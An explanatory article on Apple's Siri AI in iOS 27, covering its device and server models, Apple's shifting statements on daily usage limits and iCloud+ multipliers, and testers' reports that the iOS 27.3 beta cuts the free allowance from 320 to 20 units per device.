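# The reported cut to free Siri AI limits in iOS 27.3

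## Siri AI and the limits Apple announced from June to October 2026

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, computers and watches. Apple released it to the public with the iPhone operating system iOS 27 on 14 September 2026, still labelled a beta (a test version). It runs partly on the user's device and partly on Apple's servers, which Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple limits how much a person can use the servers each day without paying. In early December 2026, several Apple news sites reported that iOS 27.3, then in beta, would cut the free daily allowance on each device by about 94%, from 320 units to 20. Each unit is one trip to the servers.

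Apple has confirmed that daily limits exist and that some plans of iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, raise them. It has not published the free allowance, so both figures in the reported cut come from press reports. The effect of a smaller allowance would depend on what people ask the new Siri to do and how many of those requests leave the device.

### What the new Siri does

Before iOS 27, Siri mostly handled single commands, such as setting a timer, calling a contact or playing a song. In the press release *Apple introduces Siri AI*, Apple (2026) described something much closer to a chatbot with access to the user's phone. Siri AI can search messages, emails and photos for a half-remembered item, such as a restaurant a friend recommended or the confirmation number in an old hotel email. It can answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and it can look things up on the web and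 compose an answer. The user can then ask follow-up questions, so one request easily turns into five or six.

Siri AI also works across apps. In Apple's example, the user asks Siri what to bring to a potluck dinner mentioned in a text message, chooses a dish, and has the recipe added to the Notes app. Siri AI can draft and edit text almost anywhere the user types, and in Mail and Messages it can imitate the tone the user normally takes with the recipient. A Siri mode in the camera answers questions about what the camera is pointed at. A separate Siri app stores past conversations and syncs them between the user's devices.

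Apple had promised much of this in 2024. Axios pointed out in *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) that by the time Apple showed the finished assistant, its rivals had moved on to agents. These are AI tools that carry out longer jobs, such as writing code or searching complex file systems.

### Device, server and the link to Gemini

Models small enough to fit on a phone run there, and heavier work goes over the internet to Private Cloud Compute. A component that Apple calls the system orchestrator coordinates the process and uses the Spotlight index, a searchable record of the device's contents that stays on the device. A question about that old hotel booking may therefore involve a search on the phone and then, if it needs more reasoning than the phone's model can manage, processing on the servers. Apple's June announcement did not specify which requests go to the servers.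 Apple says that the servers do not store personal data, that nobody, including Apple, can access it, and that outside experts can verify these claims.

Apple's research article on the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models lists five models that share this work. The parameters in the table are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count gives a rough idea of its size.

| Model | Where it runs | What Apple has disclosed about its size or use |
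|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices only | 20 billion parameters; expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's own chips | The general-purpose server model |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's own chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks that need other software tools |

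Phones have limited working memory, so the larger of the two device models keeps its 20 billion parameters in storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time, depending on the request. When Apple announced it in June, the model ran on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, and on recent iPads, Macs and Vision Pro headsets with enough memory. Apple has not claimed that owners of those devices will need the servers less. The benefits it lists for Siri AI are nicer voices and better dictation.

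Apple also published comparisons with the previous year's models, which showed a larger improvement in the server model than in the small device model. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud, the server model, to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts and the predecessor on 8.7%, with no preference on the rest. For AFM 3 Core, the small device model, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. Apple did not include a comparison of the device models with the server models, which a user who has run out of server requests would want to see.

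Apple says it custom-built the models behind Siri AI "in collaboration with Google". Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) adds that Apple used Google's Gemini models to train its own. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* calls this distillation, a method in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, one. Which Gemini models Apple used is not public. According to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*, the cloud models are not Gemini models but Apple's own, refined with data from Google's best ones. 9to5Mac (2026) called Gemini the "backbone" of Apple's new AI work. That fairly describes where the improvement came from, but it could mislead readers about where requests go. A question to Siri AI goes to an Apple model inside Private Cloud Compute, not to Google's Gemini service.

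Google does supply hardware, though. As 9to5Mac explained in the same article, Private Cloud Compute used to run only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. For AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple worked with Google and NVIDIA to extend the system to NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud, with what Apple describes as the same privacy guarantees.

### Why a server request costs money

When a phone answers a question by itself, Apple pays nothing further, because the customer has already bought the chip and pays for the electricity. A request to Private Cloud Compute uses power in a data centre and occupies a server chip that nobody else can use until the answer is finished. Apple's costs therefore grow with use, and a person who asks fifty hard questions a day costs something like fifty times as much as a person who asks one. Apple collects the price of an iPhone once, but the phone may go on sending requests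 for years. Where the servers are in Google's data centres, Apple presumably pays Google as well, on terms Apple did not give in its article.

This reasoning is based on how such systems generally work, and Apple has not offered it. Apple says that the limited features rely on powerful server models and that limits keep the service good and reliable for everyone. Those reasons are equally consistent with a shortage of server capacity at busy hours and a wish to save money, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which applies. A monthly subscription would help with either, since it brings in regular income to offset a recurring cost.

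### Release and availability

iOS 27 arrived as a free update on 14 September, with the matching systems for iPad, Mac and Apple Watch. Siri AI came with it in English only, and children under 13 could not use it. Apple had promised French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish for October, and Apple's newsroom page dates the arrival of more languages to 26 October. Each added language presumably brought more people to the same servers.

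Apple's *WWDC26* (2026), the press release from its Worldwide Developers Conference in June, gives the fullest list of supported devices. Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max and every model from the iPhone 16 onward; the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip and iPads with an M1 chip or later; Macs with an M1 or later and the MacBook Neo; and the Vision Pro headset. An Apple Watch (Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, or SE 3) can use it only with a supported iPhone nearby. Many Apple customers own two or three of these devices, which matters because the allowance reportedly applies to each device.

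Two large markets lack Siri AI, one of them only in part. In the European Union, it is available on the Mac and the Vision Pro but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. The Watch is excluded only because it needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open themselves to competitors. According to Apple, regulators would have required it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple proposed an intermediary layer, the Trusted System Agent, which it would have rolled out over 18 months, but the European Commission refused. The EU holds Apple responsible for the delay, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*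 (2026).

Apple said in June that neither Siri AI nor its other new AI features would be available in China while it dealt with regulatory requirements. Mendes (2026), in *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI*, relayed a Bloomberg report of a partial launch. According to Hüber, in *Qwen-Chatbot*, Apple then confirmed on its Chinese website that a selection of older features would come with iOS 27.3, in beta from 4 November and in full in December, again without Siri AI. The update thus brings some Chinese users their first Apple AI features and reportedly removes most of the free server allowance for everyone else.

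### iCloud+

Users can pay for higher limits by subscribing to iCloud+, a product that had little to do with AI. It provides more space than the free version of iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Plans come with 50GB, 200GB, 2TB, 6TB or 12TB, where a terabyte (TB) is about a thousand gigabytes (GB). The cheapest costs $0.99 a month in the United States. Subscribers also get some privacy tools, such as Hide My Email, and can share the plan with five family members at no extra charge. Apple One, a bundle of Apple's subscriptions, includes up to 2TB of iCloud+ storage.

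Apple tied its AI limits to iCloud+, so it did not have to launch a new subscription. Anyone who wants more of Siri AI must also buy more storage, even if they do not need it.

### June and July: "most" iCloud+ plans

Apple first mentioned limits on 8 June, in the availability notes at the end of *WWDC26*. It wrote that some features of Apple Intelligence, its name for all its AI features including Siri AI, had daily usage limits "because they rely on powerful server models". Its only example was image generation. It did not name Siri AI, so a reader in June could easily have concluded that the limits applied only to image generation. Apple also said that "most" iCloud+ plans offered increased access and included AI support for home security cameras.

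News sites immediately tried to work out what "most" meant. MacRumors, in *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27*, took it to suggest that the $0.99 plan might not qualify but every larger one would, making four of the five plans. The camera requirements supported a narrower reading. Apple required at least 2TB for the camera features, and the June sentence treats the plans with more AI access and the plans with camera support as the same plans. That would leave the 2TB, 6TB and 12TB plans, which are still "most" of the five. Subscribers on 200GB would get more AI access under the first reading but not the second.

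On Apple's earnings call in July, Tim Cook, then the chief executive, told investors that there would be "some kind of upgrade possibilities" on iCloud+ for people who wanted more AI access, but he did not elaborate. MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* paired this with a comment by Mark Gurman, the Bloomberg reporter who covers Apple, that the plan was not new and that 2TB subscriptions had higher limits for Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features. His comment supports the narrower reading but does not settle it, because he did not say that the 200GB plan was excluded. MacRumors noted that Apple had not confirmed the point.

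Cook's remark made it clearer than the June release had that Apple saw the limits as a way to sell an upgrade, whatever other purposes they had.

### September: Siri AI joins the list

At its iPhone 18 Pro launch event on 9 September, Apple addressed the subject again in three places, using different wording in each.

Apple described the limits most mildly on stage. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri AI launches in English this month*, Lilian Rincon, Apple's vice president for AI product marketing, repeated the June wording that some features would have usage limits because they relied on powerful server models, and that most iCloud+ plans would bring increased access.

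Apple (2026) wrote in a footnote to its iPhone press release that features that rely on server models "are subject to daily usage limits". This time it listed Siri AI first, then the photo editing tools, the image generator Image Playground, and the use of Apple's cloud models in Shortcuts, an app for automating tasks. Apple said the limits could vary with the feature, the complexity of the request, the load on the system and "other factors", and that expanded access would be available for a fee "in the future".

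The same day, Apple published a support page, *Learn about Apple Intelligence usage limits*, with nearly the same list plus one new entry, apps by outside developers that use Apple's models in Private Cloud Compute. Apple again said that more access would be available for a fee, but did not say that the fee would be an iCloud+ subscription. The page mentions the storage plans only for home cameras, where the 2TB plan covers one camera, the 6TB plan two and the 12TB plan five. MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* noted that Apple had not said how much the fee would be or how it would charge it, and relied on the June announcement for the missing details.

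The footnote describes the limits as already in place, with only the paid extension still to come, but the support page says "In the future, Apple will implement usage limits" on these features. A customer who installed iOS 27 five days later could not have told from the two texts whether Siri AI was already limited. 9to5Mac's *Apple shares more details about Apple Intelligence usage limits and terms*, which followed the support page, reported that Apple had specified neither the limits nor when they would take effect.

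Both statements can be true if they refer to different things. Large online services commonly cap use, if only to stop automated abuse, and Apple may have launched with a cap so high that ordinary users would never reach it while it prepared stricter limits. The earlier allowance of 320 units in the December reports would fit that explanation. The footnote may instead have described the product as it would eventually be, and there may have been no limits on 14 September. Apple has not explained the difference, and the wording alone does not show which explanation is right.

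Apple's descriptions also differ, in a smaller way, on how a limit would work. Apple called the limits "daily" in the June release and the September footnote. On the support page it dropped the word and wrote instead that a feature that had reached its limit would return after "a time out period", without saying how long. It also wrote of reaching a limit "in a particular feature", which suggests that Siri, photo editing and image generation each have their own limit rather than sharing one. With separate limits, someone who edited twenty photos in an evening would not have used up any of their Siri allowance when they wanted to ask for directions.

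From June to the September launch, Apple did not say how many requests a free user had, what counted as a request, how much more a subscriber would get, or what the extra would cost beyond the existing price of storage.

### What Apple may change without notice

Apple published the Apple Intelligence Usage Terms together with the support page, and users accept them by using the features. The terms allow Apple to change the limits and the list of limited features "at any time". When a user reaches a limit, the feature may stop working or may work in a reduced form until the limit resets. A separate, broader clause on availability allows Apple to change, suspend, remove or disable any part of Apple Intelligence at any time without notice, and to impose limits on features or benefits "in any case and without notice or liability".

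Apple may also slow down, restrict or suspend use it considers unreasonable, regardless of any published allowance. It judges this by the volume, frequency and complexity of requests, the load on the system and patterns of use. The clause covers fraud and automated abuse, but also use that is merely "excessive", so a heavy user could in principle be restricted before using up their allowance.

Terms of this kind are common for online services, and a company launching a new and expensive service has good reason to want flexibility, since it cannot know in advance how much people will use it. But Apple's terms are very broad, with no minimum allowance, no notice period and no exception for people who pay. Apple may also change the terms, and anyone who keeps using Apple Intelligence afterwards accepts the new version. Under these terms, Apple could lower a free allowance by any amount from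 one software version to the next without telling anyone.

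## The rules Apple published with the iOS 27.3 beta on 16 November

On 16 November 2026, Apple released the second beta of iOS 27.3 and rewrote its support page on usage limits. Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026) reported that every device running the beta got a free daily allowance for AI features that use Apple's servers. Hackett's *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (2026) and Viticci's *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027* quoted the new support text at length.

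Apple replaced several vague phrases from September. The unspecified "fee" became an iCloud+ subscription, and the "time out period" became a daily reset. Apple wrote in September that it "will implement" limits, and in November that it "implements" them. But it attached the words "starting with the 27.3 release" to the paid increase, not to the limits. Gizchina took the limits to begin with the finished version of 27.3, but Apple's sentence is also consistent with limits that had existed since September and that nobody could yet pay to raise.

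### The four groups of features

Apple sorts the features into four groups and adds that the list is not complete:

- Siri AI.
- Images: the photo editing tools Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing, and Image Playground.
- Workflows and automation: the AFM Cloud and AFM Cloud Pro models in the Shortcuts app.
- Apps by outside developers that use Apple's models in Private Cloud Compute.

The September page listed the same features in five entries, with photo editing and Image Playground separate rather than merged as they are now. *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* (Khan, 2026) reports that each device gets a separate daily limit for each group. Editing many photos may therefore leave less for generating pictures, but it should not reduce the Siri allowance. All the outside apps on a phone that use Apple's servers would likewise share one allowance, so a single busy app could use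 it up for the rest.

### Everyday and advanced requests

Apple divides Siri AI requests into everyday and advanced ones, mostly by example. Its everyday requests include "Set a timer for 3 minutes" and "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street". In one of its two advanced examples, which Viticci also quotes, the user asks Siri to text Mark the party's address and tell him when they need to leave home to arrive on time. In the other, the user asks Siri to summarize a note about a trip to San Francisco and add the summary to an email draft.

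Both requests about the party end with a text to Mark. In the everyday one, the user supplies the address and Siri passes it on. In the advanced one, Siri finds the address, looks up when the party starts, estimates the journey time and works out when to leave. A user who has run out of advanced requests can still send Mark the same message, but has to look up the address and work out the departure time first.

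Hackett adds creating calendar events to the everyday requests, which he describes as free and not subject to any limit. Apple's only general definition is that advanced requests "are more complex". The four examples leave out much of what people do with a chatbot, such as asking a question that needs a web search, following up in a longer conversation or asking about what is on the screen. Since Apple says the limits apply to features that rely on server models, a request probably counts when it goes to the servers. The examples are a poor guide to which requests do, because a short question can need a much larger model than a long dictated message.

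### What happens at the limit

A user who reaches the limit gets a notice. IT之家's *苹果iOS 27.3测试版新增Siri AI每日限额，付费订阅iCloud+可提升2~20倍* (2026), a Chinese summary of a MacRumors report, says a warning also appears as the limit approaches. Once the user reaches the limit, advanced requests pause until the allowance resets or the user upgrades to an eligible iCloud+ plan. Everyday requests still work.

Nothing changes for someone who uses Siri to set timers. Velasco (2026) writes in *Your iPhone Gets a Daily Siri AI Cap Unless You Pay* that for other users the assistant will behave more as it did in the past. They lose the abilities Apple advertised as the new Siri just when they are using them most.

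Khan gives the reset rules in the most detail. Limits reset around midnight in the user's time zone, and unused requests do not carry over to the next day. There are three special cases:

- Travellers stay on the time zone of their Apple Account's region. A visitor to New York with a Japanese account would get a new allowance at ten in the morning in winter, when it is midnight in Tokyo.
- Members of a Family Sharing group follow the time zone of whoever bought the plan. A student in California on a parent's New York plan would have a reset at nine in the evening.
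- People who have not signed in to an Apple Account wait about 24 hours.

### What the paid plans add

Apple published a table of multipliers, which Hackett reproduced. The US prices below for the plans from 200GB upward are those Velasco gave.

| Plan | US price per month | Siri AI and other limited features | AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subscription | $0 | Standard device limit | Not available |
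| 50GB | $0.99 | Standard device limit | Not available |
| 200GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times the standard limit | Available |
| 2TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access |
| 6TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access |
| 12TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access |

In June, Apple had promised more access on "most" iCloud+ plans without saying which. Four of the five plans qualify, including the 200GB plan. Apple kept prices the same, according to Gizchina, and people who already pay for 200GB or more get the higher limits at no extra charge. Apple has not announced a plan that sells Siri AI access without storage.

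The cheapest way to get more Siri AI is to move from 50GB to 200GB, which costs an extra $2 a month and doubles the limit. Moving from 200GB to 2TB costs another $7 and adds three more standard limits, or about $2.33 for each. The step from 2TB to 6TB adds five more for $20, or $4 each, and the step from 6TB to 12TB costs $3 each. Few people can fill 12TB with photos and documents, so a heavy user of Siri AI who buys the largest plan is mostly paying for empty storage. IT之家 noted that Apple offers no extra AI access beyond the 12TB plan.

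People who do not pay get no access to AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts, although they get some access to everything else in the table. Cloud Pro is the model that runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres, so it may well be the one that costs Apple most per request, though Apple has not given that as the reason. The multipliers in this column are presumably relative to what a 200GB subscriber gets, because any multiple of the free access would be zero.

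### Which allowance a device uses first

Each device uses its own free allowance before drawing on the shared pool, the extra access that comes with iCloud+. Apple counts the free allowance by device, not by account, so a person with an iPhone and a Mac has two. When the iPhone's allowance runs out, they can continue on the Mac without paying.

Each plan, by contrast, has one pool of extra access, which all the subscriber's devices and all participating family members share. iMore's *I'd be mad about this if I used Siri* (2026) points out that each person does not get the full amount. According to IT之家, family members draw on the pool first come, first served. One person could use it all, though the others would still have the free allowances on their own devices.

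For this reason the multipliers in Apple's table can mislead a family. Call the free allowance on one device *L*. If "up to 2 times" describes the total for a subscriber with one iPhone, the 200GB plan must add a pool of one *L*:

- One person with one iPhone goes from *L* to 2*L*, which is the advertised doubling.
- One person with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac goes from 3*L* to 4*L*, a gain of a third.
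- Six family members with an iPhone each go from 6*L* to 7*L*, a gain of a sixth.

The same family on the 12TB plan would go from 6*L* to 25*L*, a little over four times its free total and well short of twenty. Apple's table could also mean that the pool alone is two or twenty times the standard limit, on top of what each device already has. That would add one more *L* to each total, which hardly changes the result for a family. Either way, the multiplier is closest to the actual increase for a person who lives alone and owns one device, who is probably not the typical buyer of a 12TB plan.

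### Places where iCloud+ does not raise the Siri AI limit

TecStudio's *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026), citing Apple's support document, lists Brazil, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as places where a subscription does not give extra access to Siri AI. iMore attributed the same list to Apple on 2 December. The September version of Apple's page had only a general note that features might not be available in every country. Gizchina mentions only the UK and adds that the cheapest paid plan in Canada brings no extra access, but that is the usual rule for the 50GB plan, so Canada is not a fifth exclusion.

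A British subscriber who pays for 12TB therefore has to wait until midnight, just as a free user does. The exclusion affects fewer people in the EU, because Siri AI runs only on the Mac and the Vision Pro there. Both outlets report the exclusion for Siri AI, but neither says whether a subscription in these places still raises the limits on image tools, Shortcuts and outside apps.

Apple has given no reason for the exclusion, as AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) noted. 9to5Mac suggested a connection with Apple's disputes with regulators in these places, which TecStudio rightly treats as a guess. The guess is plausible. Apple already blames EU competition law for keeping Siri AI off European iPhones, and competition authorities often look into large companies that sell one product only together with another, as Apple does here with AI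 access and storage. That would explain why Apple offers the assistant in Britain but not the upgrade. Tax, consumer law or a delay in paperwork could also explain it, and Apple has not said whether the exclusion is temporary.

### "The 2027 software releases"

The November text opens with "Starting with the 2027 software releases", which can easily mislead. Viticci took "2027" to mean the calendar year and wrote that Apple would cap Siri AI in 2027. On that reading, no limit would have applied before January.

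Apple appears to mean the version 27 systems, such as iOS 27, iPadOS 27 and macOS 27. It numbers them by the year after their release, so iOS 27 came out in September 2026. Apple had already used the phrase on its September support page, where it wrote that the next generation of Apple Intelligence would arrive "starting with the 2027 software releases". That generation arrived five days later. The November text also ties the paid increase to "the 27.3 release", which suggests that Apple is referring to the version rather than the calendar year.

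The key date is the release of iOS 27.3. Gizchina reported in mid-November that Apple had not announced it, although according to Hüber, Apple's Chinese website pointed to December.

### A "generous" limit without a number

Apple describes the free Siri AI limit as "generous" but gives no figure. Hackett called the table of plans a "Bezos chart", after the graphs without numbers on their axes that Amazon used to show at product launches. The 2TB plan costs $9.99 a month and gives five times the standard limit, but customers cannot judge whether it is worth the price because they cannot tell whether that means 50 requests a day or 5,000.

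Even if Apple had published a number, users would not have known their exact limit, because Apple kept its September warning that limits may vary with the request and the load on its systems. The multipliers are also given as "up to" figures, which set a maximum but no minimum. Under Apple's table, a subscriber who got one and a half times the standard limit on a busy day would have no grounds for complaint. There are sound technical reasons for some of this, but other companies with the same problem tell customers roughly what they are buying, and Apple could have published a typical range.

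Apple had still not published a fixed number by 2 December, when iMore compared Apple's statements with the reported cut. The figure of 20 units a day comes from testers of the beta. The table below lists what Apple has confirmed on each point and what it has not addressed.

| Subject | Apple has confirmed | Apple has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Free allowance | Each device has a daily limit for each group of features | The number, for any group |
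| What counts | Advanced Siri requests pause at the limit; everyday requests continue | How much of the allowance a given request uses |
| Paid plans | Multipliers of up to 2, 5, 10 and 20, starting with 27.3 | A guaranteed minimum, or the size of the shared pool in requests |
| Countries | iCloud+ does not raise Siri AI limits in Brazil, the EU, the UK or South Korea | The reason, and whether this will change |
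| Changes | It may alter the limits at any time | Whether it has reduced the free allowance in the beta |

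## How testers found the allowance is counted, late November

On 26 November, ten days after Apple published its rules without giving a number, a developer known as pdfu posted a long message on X about the second beta of iOS 27.3. According to IT之家's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026), pdfu had found daily limits in the beta for Siri AI and several other features. The device allowance for Siri AI was 20 units.

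Levytam (2026), in *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3*, and Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI usage limits reportedly start at 20 tokens a day*, both published the figure on 27 November. Kowalski (2026), in *Siri AI's Daily Limit Falls From 320 to 20*, reported that the numbers came from one developer's reading of the beta, so the amount of coverage doesn't show how well established the figure is.

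Better support comes from r/MacOSBeta, a Reddit forum for people who run test versions of the Mac's operating system. A poster there also arrived at 20 units, from the second beta of macOS 27.3. Marteklas (2026) described the post for a Polish technology site in *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy*.

### Code and logs

pdfu's figures come from the beta's code, as Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) reports. Code can include settings and features that Apple has written but not yet switched on. The Reddit poster used system logs, the running record a computer keeps of what its programs do. Logs cover only what happened on one machine, but they do show that it happened.

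Both methods gave 20, so neither person probably misread the number. But both were looking at the same round of test software, so they could both have found a temporary value. Apple might have set a low limit to test the counter and the warning notice, and that limit would appear in both the code and the logs.

### The allowance for each feature

pdfu found a figure for each of the four groups of features on Apple's support page.

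| Feature group | Units per device per day |
|---|---|
| Siri AI | 20 |
| Image Playground and generative photo edits | 10 |
| Cloud models in Shortcuts | 5 |
| Outside apps that use Apple's server models | 5 |

The Reddit poster's figures for images and Shortcuts match these. Apple says the 2TB plan raises the limits up to five times. IT之家 gives totals of 100, 50, 25 and 25 for one device on that plan, and the Reddit poster found that the plan adds a shared pool of 80 Siri AI units to the device's own 20. Apple's multiplier therefore appears to describe the total for a subscriber with one device, which Apple's table left unclear.

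The smaller allowances would run out quickly. If each photo edit takes one unit, someone removing strangers from holiday pictures would have to stop after ten. A shortcut that calls the cloud model every hour would use its five units within five hours. Two third-party apps that each send three requests a day would exceed the five units they share.

### What a unit is

Most of the English-language coverage calls the unit a "token". The name comes from the way Apple counts requests without attaching a name to them. Apple needs to know how much each customer has used, but it has also promised that nobody can see what a customer asks its servers. As IT之家 explains the system pdfu found, Apple splits the job in two:

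1. The phone first contacts the Token Granting Service. This service has the user's identity and checks how much of the allowance is left, but it does not receive the question.
2. If enough is left, the service sends back a batch of single-use tokens, usually five for the limited features, and the phone stores them.
3. Each time the phone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute, it spends one token. The token proves that the user still has some allowance and does not reveal who the user is.
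4. As the user makes more requests, the phone fetches further batches.

This works much like a fairground with a ticket booth, where the clerk sees the customer's face but the ride attendant sees only a ticket.

Tokens can be used only on the device that fetched them. pdfu also found separate balances for the device, the account and the family, with the device's balance used first. This is consistent with Apple's statement that each device uses its free allowance before drawing on the shared pool.

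If the service subtracts all five units in a batch from a family's shared pool as soon as it issues them, one person's phone could hold four unspent tokens while another family member gets a notice that nothing is left. This would not happen if the service subtracted units only when a phone spends them. IT之家 does not say which method Apple uses.

### Tokens of another kind

Readers may know the word "token" in a different sense from other AI services. Language models split text into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge software developers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. Twenty tokens of that kind make about one short sentence, so a reader who confused the two senses would think Apple's allowance absurdly small. IT之家 added a note to its article to prevent this confusion.

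The number of text tokens rises with the length of the question and the answer, and so roughly with the work the model does. Apple instead counts each trip to the servers as one token, whatever the trip's size. Summarizing a ten-page document in one trip would use one of Apple's tokens, while a short question that needs two trips would use two.

Apple seems to be planning to correct this. pdfu found a "refund" system, not yet active, that would deduct fewer units for simple requests. If Apple switches it on, 20 units will cover more requests than they do in the beta.

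### The bookshop example

pdfu's example is a request to find a bookshop that is open now. A language model cannot answer this from its training, because it needs to know where the user is and which shops are open at that hour. Siri AI therefore has to work in steps. It plans the task by deciding what information it needs and where to get it. It then runs a tool, in this case presumably a map search. Finally, it turns the search results into an answer. Gizchina explains that each of these steps can be a separate trip to Private Cloud Compute.

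The bookshop request used two units, although it has three steps. Probably a server model planned the search, the phone ran it, and a server model then used the results to write the answer, so only the first and last steps counted. Neither Gizchina nor IT之家 breaks down the two units, so this is only the most likely explanation.

IT之家 reports that a complex task may use two or three units. The free allowance of 20 units a day would cover ten such tasks at two units each, or six at three units each with two units left over. A person whose requests each need only one trip would get twenty.

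Follow-up questions also count if they go to the servers. Someone who uses Siri to find the bookshop might then ask whether it sells second-hand books, how late it stays open, which bus goes there and whether there is a café nearby. If the first question and these four each use two units, they take up half the day's 20 units. Apple designed the new Siri for this kind of conversation, which is much harder to fit into the allowance than a few unrelated questions.

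The allowance is also hard to plan around. The number of units a request uses depends on how Siri AI breaks up the task, which the user does not see, so two questions that sound equally simple may use different amounts. Basic commands, such as setting a timer, use no units.

### Opening a conversation

The Reddit poster found that starting a new conversation with Siri AI used at least one unit, even if the user sent nothing. Marteklas hopes this is a bug in the beta, and it may well be, but it could also be a side effect of a deliberate choice. Programs often contact a server as soon as the user opens them so that the first answer comes faster, and a system that counts every contact would deduct a unit for that one too.

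If Apple left this unchanged, a person who opened and closed Siri AI twenty times could use up the whole allowance without asking anything. People who start a new conversation for every question would also use more of it than those who continue an old one. It is unclear whether the two units in pdfu's example include this opening charge. If they do not, a bookshop request in a new conversation would use three units, and the allowance would cover six such requests rather than ten.

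Bugs like this are easy to fix, and companies release betas partly to find them. This finding is therefore weaker evidence about the finished version than the figure of 20, which two people found in different ways.

### Separate budgets in 16 regions

Gizchina reports that pdfu found the four separate feature budgets active in 16 regions, including the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Mexico. Elsewhere, devices draw batches of units from one general pool. Gizchina gives the United Kingdom as an example.

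With a general pool, making pictures in the morning would presumably leave fewer units for Siri in the afternoon. The headline figure of 20 may not apply to British users, and they cannot tell from pdfu's figures whether they would get more or less than Americans, because Gizchina does not give the size of the general pool.

The UK is also one of the places where iCloud+ does not raise the Siri AI limit, and none of those places is among the six regions that Gizchina names. Apple may need the separate budgets to sell increases to them, which would have given it little reason to set them up where it sells no increase. But the other ten regions could include places where iCloud+ does not raise the limit. Apple may also be introducing the new system a few countries at a time. Its support page describes separate limits for each group of features and does not mention a general pool.

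### Mahmoud Itani's test for Macworld

Mahmoud Itani of the magazine Macworld reached the limit before anyone had published a number for it. iTouch.hu's *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026), a Hungarian summary of his article, appeared on 19 November, three days after Apple released the beta. Itani shared the 2TB plan with his family and used Siri AI on an iPhone, an Apple TV and other devices. Simple requests, such as sending a message or asking about the weather, used up the day's allowance. Siri then switched to a less capable model that could not do complex tasks.

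iTouch.hu says that this happened within a short time, and Gizchina that it took "a handful of fairly light tasks". Neither gives the number of requests or the hours that passed.

His experience is hard to square with pdfu's figures. A person with the 2TB plan and one iPhone should have 100 units, and each further device should add 20. Even at three units per request, 100 units would cover 33 requests, which is a good deal more than a handful. There are several possible reasons for the gap:

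- Other members of his family may have used part of the shared pool that day.
- The beta may not yet have added the paid units to his account. With only the free 20 on each device, seven requests at three units each would be enough to reach the limit on one of them.
- The beta may have charged him for things that should be free, such as opening a conversation.
- Apple may have lowered the limit for a time, since it says that limits can vary with the load on its systems.

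Sending a simple message is an everyday request, which should not use the allowance. Itani's messages may have used it because Siri had to look something up first, or because the beta counted them by mistake.

The retelling may also have introduced errors. iTouch.hu calls the 2TB plan the largest, although it mentions the 6TB plan later in the same article. It also includes the Apple TV, which Apple did not list in June among the devices that would support Siri AI. Details such as the weather question therefore deserve some caution.

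Itani's test of the beta shows that the limit was already working in November and that a paying customer could reach it with ordinary use. It doesn't show how often other people would reach it, because he may use Siri more than most, and a journalist trying out a new feature probably asks more questions than usual. It also doesn't give a reliable figure for the allowance. To get one, he would have had to count his requests on a single device while nobody else used the family's shared allowance, then repeat the test on the finished version of iOS 27.3.

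## The reported cut from 320 to 20, 1 and 2 December

For the first few days after pdfu's post, people saw 20 units a day only as a low limit. On 28 November, Gizchina asked whether it was too small and compared it with Apple's word "generous", but mentioned no earlier allowance. On 1 December, news sites began comparing the beta with the previous version, 27.2, which reportedly gave each device 320 units a day. The figure was still 20, but people who already knew that Apple planned to limit a free feature now read that they would lose most of their existing allowance.

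### How the comparison spread

AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) reported on 1 December that Apple was cutting Siri AI queries "across the board, even when paying for iCloud+", by 93% for some users. Kowalski reported the fall from 320 to 20 in a headline the same day. Nineteen minutes later, Marteklas published a fuller comparison on the Polish site CHIP, giving the 27.2 limits for Siri AI, image tools and Shortcuts.

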